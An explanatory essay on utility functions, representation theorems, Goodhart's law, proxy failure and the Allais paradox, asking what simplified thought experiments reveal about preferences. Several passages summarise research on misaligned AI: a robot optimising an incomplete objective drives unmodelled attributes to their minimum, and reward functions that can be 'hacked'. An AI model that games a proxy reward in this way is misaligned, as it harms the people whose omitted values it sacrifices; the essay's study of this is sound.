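# Simplified test cases and utility functions: what toy scenarios leave out of our preferences

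## What does it mean for a utility function to represent someone's preferences?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes someone prefers. Economists use them to predict what people will buy and which risks they will insure against. Decision theorists use them to work out what a rational person would choose, given that person's beliefs and desires. Some moral philosophers use the same mathematics to rank outcomes by how good they are.

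People who argue about these theories rely heavily on simplified cases, which are invented situations that leave out most features of ordinary life and stipulate the rest, so that readers can judge one principle by itself. But a utility function might match someone's preferences only in ordinary circumstances, or only at a certain level of detail, and simplifying a situation may remove whatever made the match hold. How serious this worry is depends on what the function's numbers mean, which is less than most people expect.

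### From a ranking to numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who would rather go to Bangkok than Amsterdam, and would rather go to Cardiff than either. Her preference ordering ranks the options by which of any two she would rather have. Many economists take "prefers" to mean "chooses when both are on offer". Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is more desirable. That judgement normally explains the choice, but a person can still choose the other option.

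We can turn the ranking into a utility function by assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 2 to Bangkok and 3 to Cardiff. Assigning 0, 99 and 100 works just as well, as does any other list of numbers that rises in the same order. The 99 does not mean that she likes Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff, because the ranking contains only the order of her preferences. Utility functions of this kind are called ordinal, and they require little of a person's preferences. For any finite set of options, one exists exactly when the person can compare every pair and her comparisons never run in a circle.

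Numbers that only record the order of someone's preferences are not enough to compare gambles. Suppose one coin toss leads to outcomes with the numbers 2 and 4, and another to outcomes with the numbers 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged, but the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second toss looks better. If utility only records order, then the advice to pick the gamble with the highest average utility is empty. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces this threat to the "ordinalists", economists who wanted to give up the idea of utility as a quantity. It credits the answer to Frank Ramsey, who noticed in 1926 that a person's choices under uncertainty reveal more than her ranking of outcomes does. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar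 Morgenstern in 1944.

Their method is to ask the traveller to choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the lottery, and when p is close to 0 she takes Bangkok. At some tipping point in between, she does not mind which she gets. If the tipping point is 3/4, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, the expected utility of the lottery (each prize's number times its probability, summed) is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. She likes Bangkok exactly as much as this lottery, so Bangkok gets 3/4 as well. If her tipping point were 1/10 instead, Bangkok would get 1/10, only slightly more than Amsterdam.

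The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be 4, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Every number on the new scale is four times the old one plus one. Decision theorists therefore describe such a function as unique only up to scale and zero point. Temperature works the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in where zero is and how big a degree is. Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that the ratios between differences are the same on all the permissible scales. On either scale here, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. It makes no sense to call one holiday twice as good as another, because that depends on where zero is. The numbers also can't be used to compare people. Two travellers with the same tipping point get the same numbers, even if one has dreamed of Cardiff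 all her life and the other dislikes all three cities but Cardiff least.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

That calculation assumed, without justification, that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four axioms, which are conditions on her preferences.

- Completeness: of any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Sartre's young man, who must either care for his sick mother or join the French Resistance, may fail this condition. He might think about it for months and still neither prefer one course nor find the two equally good.
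- Transitivity: if she likes Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, then she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Someone whose preferences went in a circle would swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam, ending where she began with less money.
- Continuity: whenever one option lies between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Many people deny that any chance of death, however small, is worth $10. But the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill that they have dropped.
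- Independence: if she likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, then she likes a coin toss between Cardiff and a week at home at least as much as a toss between Bangkok and a week at home. The week at home is common to both gambles, so it should not affect the comparison.

Independence is the most contentious of the four. It sounds compelling in the abstract, but in some famous examples people violate it without seeming irrational.

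The theorem is that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these four conditions if and only if there is a function u, assigning numbers to outcomes, such that she likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a lottery that yields outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …. The function u is unique up to the choice of scale and zero point. Theorems showing that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising the expected value of some function are called representation theorems.

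The conditions suffice for roughly the following reason. Continuity guarantees a tipping point for every outcome between the worst and the best, and that tipping point becomes the outcome's number. Independence then lets us replace any prize in a gamble with a lottery she likes equally well. For example, if a gamble gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, we can replace Bangkok with its equivalent, a 3/4 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. The gamble then becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. (This step assumes that she cares only about the overall chances, not about how many draws it takes to settle them.) The expected utility of the original gamble was 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0, which is also 3/8. Any gamble over the three cities can be reduced in this way to some chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise, and she will prefer whichever gamble gives the higher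 chance of Cardiff. So we can infer, without asking her about either gamble, that she should prefer a 40 per cent chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, to the even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam.

The argument starts from preferences and derives numbers from them, though it is easy to get this backwards. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) says that someone who meets the conditions will choose "as though" maximising the expected value of a utility function. The traveller need not calculate anything or have numbers in her head. The theorem doesn't establish whether the numbers also measure something real about her, such as how strongly she wants things. If her preferences violate one of the axioms, no function represents them in this sense. A persuasive counterexample to independence, for example, would be a much more serious problem for the theory than a wrong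 number, because there would be no right number to replace it with.

### What "approximate" can mean

Nobody meets the four conditions perfectly, so a utility function can at best approximate a real person's preferences. It can do this in several quite different ways, which fail in different circumstances.

A utility function may fit someone's preferences over a limited range of situations. Binmore compares this to Euclid's geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Greek geometers who measured triangles in their own neighbourhood would have confirmed this very closely, but it fails for large triangles on a round earth. A triangle that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back up to the pole has three right angles. It would be a mistake to assume from accurate local measurements that the rule holds for triangles of every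 size, and Binmore thinks many economists make this kind of mistake about rational choice. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended the theorem to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities, thought it "preposterous" to apply his own theory outside what he called a small world. Binmore explains a small world as one where a person can work out in advance what everything she might later learn would imply. Similarly, a function that we build from three holidays and some moderate odds may predict the traveller's next holiday very well but be a terrible guide to what she would risk for a one-in-a-million chance of living to 200.

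A function can also rank outcomes correctly but misrepresent someone's preferences between gambles. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, describe someone who values having both health and wealth at 5, health alone at 2, wealth alone at 1, and neither at 0. A simpler function that gives two points for health and one for wealth produces totals of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which puts the four outcomes in the right order. But suppose the person can either toss one fair coin to get both or neither, or toss two coins, one for health and one for wealth. Both gambles give an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, so the simpler function values each at 1.5. By the original numbers, the single coin is worth 2.5 and the two coins are worth 2. The simpler function misses this difference because it scores health and wealth separately, and so leaves out the extra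 value this person places on having them together.

The points system ignores interactions between features, but anyone who writes down a utility function for a realistic decision has to ignore some of them. Two yes-or-no features give four combinations to assess. Each further feature doubles that number, so twenty give more than a million. The points system would also rank sure outcomes correctly. It goes wrong only on gambles that differ in how they pair health with wealth, and someone who had never offered such a gamble would have no reason to suspect a problem.

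Finally, a function may be slightly off almost everywhere. The traveller puts her tipping point at 3/4, but on another day she might have put it at 0.7 or 0.8. Bangkok's number is then between 0.7 and 0.8, which is too vague to predict whether she would give up Bangkok for a 77 per cent chance of Cardiff, but precise enough to predict that she would for a 95 per cent chance. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky observe that people make transitive choices most of the time, although most individuals occasionally make circular ones. Errors like these mostly affect choices between options that are nearly equal in value. Applying a function outside its range seems more dangerous, because the error can grow without limit and we can't detect it from the cases where the function worked.

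### What the theory is a theory of

A counterexample can damage one use of a theory and be irrelevant to another, so whether it matters also depends on what the theory was for. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use expected utility theory to explain and predict choices and also to prescribe them. In ethics, the theory also serves as part of an account of what is good.

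A shopper comparing three cars might prefer B to A because it is faster, C to B because it is safer, and A to C because it is prettier. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

If the theory describes how people behave, the shopper is evidence against it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many shoppers are like her. Any description of human behavior will have a few exceptions, but a large and predictable pattern of them would be a reason to look for a better description.

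If the theory is a standard of rational choice, the number of shoppers who violate it is very weak evidence against it, since a standard can be correct even though people often fall short of it. A defender will point out that this shopper could lose money by trading in circles, and will expect her to revise her preferences once she notices. A shopper who notices, understands the argument, and still has a good reason to keep her preferences would be a stronger objection. The complaint that nobody could calculate expected utilities in daily life doesn't refute the standard. As Thoma explains, the theory could be right about which choices are rational and still be bad advice on how to reach them, if people do better by following simple rules of thumb.

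In ethics, utilities may represent how good outcomes are, regardless of what anyone prefers. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that people ought to maximise expected moral goodness. The question is then whether C could be better than B, B better than A, and A better than C, whatever the shopper prefers. Larry Temkin has argued that there is no reason to rule this out when different features matter in different comparisons. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Either the comparison changes something about the car, in which case a full description of the car should include that change, or it changes nothing and cannot affect how good the car is. A consequentialist could accept everything psychologists have discovered about how people choose without changing her theory. She would have more trouble with a case in which the act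 with the most expected good seems plainly wrong, and would have to decide how far to trust that reaction.

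## How does a simplified test case resemble a measure that has become a target?

A theory that fits ordinary cases may fail in an invented one, much as a useful statistic may become useless once someone tries to raise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the point about statistics to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) retells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made huge quantities of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and nails more like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for total weight.

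The planners used the number of nails as a proxy, a simpler measure in place of what they valued. It would have worked well enough if nobody had tried hard to raise it. Similarly, a simple theory of what people want might match our preferences in everyday situations but fail in a thought experiment whose author takes one value to its extreme and removes the others.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

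Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates each with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

- Regressional: height is only one part of skill, so whoever picks the tallest people gets less skill than their height suggests. A random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who was only 6'3".
- Extremal: at extreme heights the relationship itself breaks down. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8'11". He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.
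- Causal: someone who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial: players who know that teams look for height lie about theirs.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. It is also the mildest kind. A coach who knows only the candidates' heights should still prefer the taller ones, but expect less of them than their height suggests.

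The extremal kind is the closest to what might go wrong in a thought experiment, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways it happens. In one, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but our formula for it is too simple. Suppose the value of eating n biscuits is n − n²/20. One biscuit is worth 0.95 and two are worth 1.8, so anyone who has only eaten one or two will find "value equals number of biscuits" a good rule. Under that rule, twenty biscuits would be worth 20, but they are actually worth nothing. Binmore's triangles are another example, since the earth is just as curved in the geometers' neighbourhood, but the effect there is too small to notice.

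The other possibility is that the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Wind speed depends on altitude differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. Better measurements near the ground could improve a formula that was too simple, but they would not reveal a change that only begins higher up.

### A proxy that leaves something out

In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, only happiness and beauty matter, in amounts x and y, and the true utility of a state of the world is x + y. Neither amount can be negative. Resources are limited, so possible states must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and each extra unit of happiness or beauty takes twice the resources of the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so we maximise x alone.

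If we start at (3, 3), the cost is 8 + 8 = 16 and true utility is 6. We have resources to spare, so we can first raise happiness without reducing beauty, which takes us to about (3.58, 3) and raises true utility to 6.58. After that, raising happiness further means reducing beauty. At (4, 2) the cost is exactly 20 and true utility is back down to 6. But happiness can still go up, so we continue to the corner at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. This last move gives up two units of beauty for a quarter of a unit of happiness. The best possible state was a balanced one at about (3.32, 3.32), with a true utility of 6.64.

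If we had started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, the same corner would have been an improvement. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Armstrong separates two claims: that maximising a proxy differs from maximising the real objective, and that maximising the proxy too far does harm by the standard of the real objective. In Neth's example, the first claim is true wherever we start, but whether the second is true depends on our starting utility.

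Neth takes the model from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In it, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximises a function of only some of them. The attributes compete for resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its function will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly without affecting its score and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that does count, so it would not yet have reached a final state.

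In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the objective. As the site optimises this objective, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they include.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal", since the attribute may hardly matter. To guarantee harm, they need a further condition they call compactness. Roughly, if a missing attribute could fall without limit, true utility would fall too, whatever the robot did with the resources it saved. Neth objects that the guarantee only applies when the attribute's lowest possible value is low enough. For example, someone who starts at (2, 2) escapes harm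 because beauty can't go below zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two other conditions.

- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true utility, at least one of the missing features is above its minimum. If so, maximising the proxy never reaches the best state.
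- Actual Balance: some missing feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off than we are.

In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state includes 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), since the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Given Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the harm follows almost immediately from Actual Balance, so the main difficulty is deciding whether the condition is true. Neth finds it plausible because the world seems to be at least somewhat well-rounded. The condition also requires only an ordinal utility function, because it refers only to which states are better than others.

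Neth argues that starting with preferences, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, doesn't avoid the problem, even though nobody then has to write down a utility function. A person who maximises a bad proxy still satisfies their axioms, which require her preferences to be coherent, and preferences that ignore beauty altogether can be coherent.

Neth also calls the model itself a proxy for what it describes. The model includes no uncertainty, and its results concern the long run, so we can't use it to tell how soon a proxy will fail.

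### Small errors and failures to generalise

x is a terrible proxy for x + y at the corner but a very good one near (3, 3). The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can add 3 to the proxy, and x + 3 equals x + y wherever y is 3. If beauty stayed within 0.1 of 3 in every state we could reach, maximising happiness would give us at most 0.2 less utility than maximising x + y.

The same reasoning works for any proxy that is within some small number ε of true utility everywhere. Let B be the option with the highest true utility and P the option with the highest proxy value. P's true utility is at least its proxy value minus ε. P's proxy value is at least B's, which is at least B's true utility minus ε. So choosing P instead of B loses at most 2ε of true utility. For example, if ε is 1, options worth 10 and 8.1 might have proxy values of 9 and 9.1. We would choose the second option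 and lose 1.9, but we could never lose more than 2. The same limit applies to gambles, because the average of several errors no larger than ε is also no larger than ε.

The vagueness in the traveller's tipping point is therefore not very dangerous. If her numbers are all within 0.05 of the truth, she can lose at most 0.1, a tenth of the difference between Amsterdam and Cardiff, however many options she has and however carefully she maximises. A proxy that leads to a disaster must be badly wrong somewhere, even if it is accurate in every situation anyone has examined. Wentworth describes Goodhart's law as a failure to generalise. Optimisation tends to push things into new conditions, where the proxy does not work as intended.

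We might still want a simplification that is never wrong about which of two options is better, even if it is sometimes wrong about how much better. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) show that this is usually impossible. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. When someone can randomise freely among courses of action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks everything exactly as the true function does, or if one of the two functions is constant. Leaving out some terms or ignoring fine distinctions usually doesn't produce an unhackable proxy.

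The points system for health and wealth had this problem, since it ranked sure outcomes correctly but not all gambles. Non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of options, so the problem arises from allowing every possible mixture. We should expect almost any simplification to rank some pair of gambles wrongly, but the result is no reason to expect a large mistake.

### Theories that agree on ordinary cases

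Moral theories can also agree over a familiar range and then diverge. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, observes that when two quantities are correlated, the highest value of one often does not occur with the highest value of the other. The average NBA player is about 6'7", but many thousands of taller American men do not play in the NBA. Lewis explains that if we plot two correlated quantities against each other, the points form something like an ellipse, which has no sharp tip, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest.

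*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) applies this first to happiness. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotions and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. It is still easy to tell that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander suggests that children learn the word from clear cases like these. Two people could therefore learn slightly different concepts and not notice until they are asked about a less clear case, such as whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

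He thinks morality works in a similar way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict rules all agree that we should give to charity and should not steal from the poor. They disagree when each takes their own principle to its limit. The utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believer might have us all singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

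Alexander then begins to doubt his metaphor, because people with very strong arms still have fairly strong grips, while the believer sees a universe full of euphoric nervous tissue as an abomination, not as second best. He switches to a map of the trains around San Francisco, where several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split toward opposite ends of the region. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the tails coming apart as regressional, but Alexander's trains look extremal. If the divergence were only regressional, people unsure which theory was right could follow any of them and expect a fairly good result by the others' standards, whereas on the train map they could end up as far as possible from where they wanted to be.

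One argument for using extreme cases is that if all the theories agree about ordinary life, only cases where they disagree can provide evidence for one over another. Alexander answers that our intuitions also formed where the theories agree. When the theories diverge, he feels drawn to all of them at once, so every option seems repugnant. One of his readers replied that anyone who proposes a morality should also describe the worlds in which it works.

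Alexander says this is only a problem for people like him, who think that ethics is about our own conception of morality. Someone who believes in independent moral facts can say that one theory is correct at the extremes. But she still has to find out which one, and if her evidence consists of intuitions about cases, she needs a reason to trust them at the extremes.

### From optimisers to authors

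Suppose a philosopher wants to know whether anything besides happiness matters. She describes a world of very happy people in which nothing is beautiful, and asks whether it is better than ours. In Neth's model, this world is on the same edge as the corner where the optimiser stopped. But nobody is optimising the world towards her thought experiment. The optimiser removed beauty to get more happiness, whereas she stipulates that there is none so that her readers can judge happiness by itself.

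The optimiser's budget prevents it from pushing happiness (x) above 4.25, and by then true utility has fallen because gaining the extra happiness meant losing so much beauty (y). The philosopher, however, can stipulate a thousand units of happiness. If true utility is x + y, a world at (1,000, 0) is far better than ours, and someone who looked only at x would judge it correctly. So in this model, an extreme case doesn't necessarily make a simple theory fail. To make the theory fail, the philosopher has to choose a small gain in happiness and a large loss of beauty, such as (4, 0) instead of (3, 3). The theory might also fail because the value of happiness depends on what else there is, but then x + y was the wrong formula for true utility.

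Many authors hold the other values constant instead of removing them. This is harmless when utility is a simple sum, because raising one feature from 1 to 2 adds the same utility whether the other feature is 3 or 0, but it can mislead when the features interact. The person in Bacchus and Grove's example places extra value on having both health and wealth, so health is worth 2 to her if she is poor and 4 if she is rich. A test case in which she has no wealth would correctly show what health is worth to her when poor, but anyone who applied that result to her when rich would underestimate the value of health by half.

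Some things also stay constant in ordinary experience, and a thought experiment can sometimes correct for this. In a reply to Armstrong, a reader imagines someone whose true utility is x + 2y but who has only ever lived with y at 10. She concludes that she cares only about x. The two features share a pool of resources, so x + y can't exceed 20. Starting from x = 2, she raises x to 10 without reducing y, and her utility goes from 22 to 30. If she continues until x is 20, y falls to 0 and her utility falls to 20, below the 22 she started with. If someone had asked her to imagine life without y, she might have realised that she cared about it before she lost any.

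That depends on whether she can tell how she would feel about a life so unlike her own. In the reader's example, as in Neth's, the true utility function is given, so we know the proxy is at fault when the two disagree. With a thought experiment we have only the theory and the reader's reaction, and the reaction may be just as unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

### What a successful search shows

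According to Kurth-Nelson (2024), proxy failure involves a target and an agent that optimises for an approximation of it. A thought experiment has no such agent, but its author may have searched extensively for it. A philosopher who doubts a theory looks for a case where it conflicts as much as possible with her readers' intuitions, and she has little reason to write about the many cases where they agree. Manheim and Garrabrant's first two kinds of failure require only this kind of selection, not any intervention in the world. The main difference is that the philosopher is looking for the error, whereas an optimiser runs into it by accident while looking for a high proxy value.

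Suppose that every simple theory disagrees with our preferences somewhere. The result of Skalse and colleagues makes this plausible, although it is about reward functions, not moral theories. A sufficiently patient philosopher would then find a counterexample to any simple theory, whether the theory was an excellent approximation of our preferences or a poor one. The mere existence of a counterexample therefore gives us hardly any evidence about how good the approximation is.

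Suppose we value happiness, x, and beauty, y, equally, so that our true utility is x + y, and compare two proxies for it, happiness alone and the weighted sum x + 0.9y. Even the weighted sum has counterexamples, since it counts gaining 0.95 units of happiness and losing one unit of beauty as an improvement when it is a slight loss. But maximising happiness alone leaves us about 2.4 units below the best possible state, while maximising the weighted sum leaves us only about 0.004 below it. So we learn more from the size of a disagreement, and from how far from ordinary life it arises, than from its existence. Bacchus and Grove's counterexample to the points system for health and wealth needs only two coins, which makes it more damaging than one involving a universe of rats.

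Only someone who offers her theory as an approximation can use this defence. If a utilitarian claims that maximising happiness is right in every possible case, one genuine counterexample refutes her claim, even if every rival theory would fail too. She can still argue that the intuition is mistaken, but she can't dismiss the case as too far-fetched, because her claim covers every possible case.

Some simple theories may not fail anywhere. Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is not inevitable, and gives an example from engineering. A designer wants to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. If she only makes sure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the internal signals, an adversary can still recover information using more complicated statistics. But the adversary can learn nothing about them from the radio signal if she makes sure that the two have zero mutual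 information, which means that neither reveals anything about the other.

However, a reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* noticed that the radio signal and the device's electricity use might each reveal nothing alone, but an adversary who had both could work out the secret key. The key was secure in the example only because the example left out the adversary's other sources of information. If there is a theory of value that would survive any search, each counterexample to a simpler theory is a reason to keep looking for it, though adding an exception for every case risks overfitting.

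How much an extreme counterexample matters in practice depends on how hard someone is going to maximise. A person who uses a utility function to choose holidays will never get near the corner of Neth's diagram, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would go straight there. Alexander says that utilitarianism works fine while creating and destroying people is hard, but splits into several awful versions once it becomes easy. A case can be too remote to teach us much about a person's present preferences and still be a fair test of a rule she plans to give to a powerful optimiser.

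## When can the details of a decision be left out without changing the answer?

People simplify when they make decisions, just as philosophers do when they invent cases. When the traveller compares Cardiff with Bangkok, she gives each city a single number, although a week in Cardiff could go well or badly in thousands of ways and she cares about most of them. If leaving out these details usually changed the answer, nobody could use decision theory in practice, and we could learn very little about preferences from simplified cases.

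### Small worlds and grand worlds

In Savage's terminology, a small world is a decision described with only a few coarse outcomes, and the grand world is the same decision with everything the person cares about spelled out. Even a gift of a million dollars is a gamble in the grand world because, as Thoma and Weisberg (2017) point out in *Risk writ large*, the recipient could still lose the money in a lawsuit or a stock market crash, or have health problems that cancel out the gain.

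Details can be left out when the best option in the simplified "small world" is also the best in the fully detailed "grand world". Loui (2013), in *Defeasible Decisions*, describes Savage's solution as an ideal in which every consideration that is not explicit in the model is already implicit in it, so making one explicit could never change the decision.

Expected utility theory can meet this ideal because averaging in stages gives the same result as averaging all at once. On the traveller's scale, Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1. Suppose that Cardiff is worth 1.6 to her in the sun and 0.8 in the rain, and that the chance of sun is 1/4. The average is 1/4 × 1.6 + 3/4 × 0.8 = 1, so her value for Cardiff already includes the weather. Now suppose she has a 3/4 chance of going to Cardiff and otherwise goes to Amsterdam. If she ignores the weather, the lottery is worth 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. If she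 includes it, she has a 3/16 chance of sunny Cardiff and a 9/16 chance of rainy Cardiff, and the lottery is worth 3/16 × 1.6 + 9/16 × 0.8 = 0.3 + 0.45, which is also 0.75.

The two answers always agree, because multiplying an average by 3/4 is the same as multiplying each of its parts by 3/4 and adding them up. If she also divided rainy Cardiff into good and bad hotels, the total would still be 0.75. Decision theorists call a rule partition invariant if it gives the same answer however finely we divide the outcomes. But the coarse outcome has to be the same gamble wherever it appears. If one lottery offers Cardiff in July and another offers it in January, she needs a separate number for each.

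Some sensible-looking rules change their answer when an irrelevant detail is added. In *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, Denœux (2019) imagines an investor who has no idea which of three economic scenarios will happen, and so gives them equal weight. The first stock would pay 49, 70 or 2, and the second would pay 22, 76 or 25. Their averages are 40.3 and 41, so she buys the second. But if she splits the first scenario in two, according to whether there is life on Mars, and gives equal weight to the resulting four scenarios, the averages become 42.5 and 36.25, and she buys the first stock. If she then learned that there is no life on Mars, she would switch back to the second. An expected utility maximiser avoids this because splitting a scenario also splits its probability.

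### Finding the right averages

Partition invariance guarantees that a small world with the right numbers gives the right answer, but the right numbers are averages over the details we wanted to ignore. Loui gives an example in which he is deciding whether to rent an Alfa, and there is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values renting the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 3.4. An economy car is worth 2, so he should rent the Alfa. When he also considers how dissatisfied his department chairman will be, the values fall to 8 and −4, the expected utility falls to 0.8, and the economy car is better.

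Savage could answer that the original 10 and −1 were wrong because they should have included the chairman's reaction. That is true, but Loui could have corrected them only by thinking about the chairman. Loui's solution is to accept that considering more can change the decision, and to keep enlarging the model while there is time.

Sometimes a person can ignore a consideration without having averaged over it. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, prove that two conditions are enough for this. The first is that her utility is the sum of a part she considers and a part she doesn't, or that sum plus a multiple of their product. The second is that the events she considers are independent of the events she doesn't. If her utility is just the sum, she doesn't need independence.

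The person in Bacchus and Grove's example satisfies the condition on utility, because she values health at 2, wealth at 1, and having both at 5, which is 2 + 1 + (2 × 1). Suppose she has an even chance of becoming rich but considers only her health when choosing between tablets, which would cure her with probability 0.5, and surgery, which would cure her with probability 0.4. If both chances are independent of wealth, she is right to choose the tablets, because their full expected utility is 2 and the surgery's is 1.7. But suppose the tablets always work if she turns out poor and never if she turns out rich, while the surgery works only if she turns out rich, and then with probability 0.8. The overall chances of a cure are still 0.5 and 0.4, so she still chooses the tablets. Their expected utility is now only 1.5, however, while the surgery's is 2.1, because it tends to give her health when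 she also has wealth. If having both were worth only 3, the tablets would still be better, by 1.5 to 1.3.

So whether she can leave out wealth depends on how wealth interacts with health and whether the two are correlated. She can't tell either from the small world alone.

This assumes that she already has grand-world preferences for the small world to match. Shafer (1986) emphasises in *Savage Revisited* that people construct their preferences, their probabilities and the small worlds in which they judge them. On his view, an expected utility calculation is an argument by analogy between someone's decision and a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be convincing for a decision about insurance but much less so for one about whether to have children. Shafer also argues that Savage's case for his theory as a standard of rationality relies on assumptions that experiments have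 refuted.

Binmore objects that Savage's axioms only require a person's decisions to be consistent, and that consistency isn't always worth what must be given up for it. For example, physicists know that quantum theory and relativity conflict where they overlap, but they keep both because each is accurate in its own domain. Binmore thinks Savage valued consistency mainly as a way of testing gut feelings. A person makes snap judgements, works out what they imply in various situations, and revises them until they agree. She can finish only if she can survey her situation in advance. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains that Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds, where "look before you leap" applies, from large ones, where "cross that bridge when you come to it" does.

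Someone in a large world may be unable to settle on probabilities. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, adds that she may not know what an option would lead to, or may have failed to think of some possibilities at all. Averaging over the possibilities she has thought of can't account for any she has missed.

### The Allais gambles

Savage's best-known revision of his own judgement involves a puzzle from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

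- A: $1 million for certain.
- B: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- C: a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.
- D: an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, and otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer A to B because they would rather have a certain million than take even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of the same people prefer C to D because the chances of winning are nearly the same and C's prize is five times as large.

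No utility function fits this pair of choices. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of the two prizes. Preferring A to B requires u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.1u(5), which simplifies to 0.11u(1) > 0.1u(5). Preferring C to D requires 0.1u(5) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the first inequality.

The independence axiom fails. The reason is easier to see if we turn the gambles into a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins.

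| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 wins, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Under independence, we should ignore those tickets, and without them A is identical to D and B is identical to C. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer D to C.

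Savage had originally chosen the equivalents of A and C with smaller prizes. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) reports that the economists Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow had made the same choices. But after redrawing the problem as numbered tickets, Savage switched from C to D and wrote that he had "corrected an error". The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) quotes his explanation that preferences, being entirely subjective, can't be in error in one important sense, but can be in a subtler one. By his own standards, leaving out 89 of the 100 tickets had improved his judgement.

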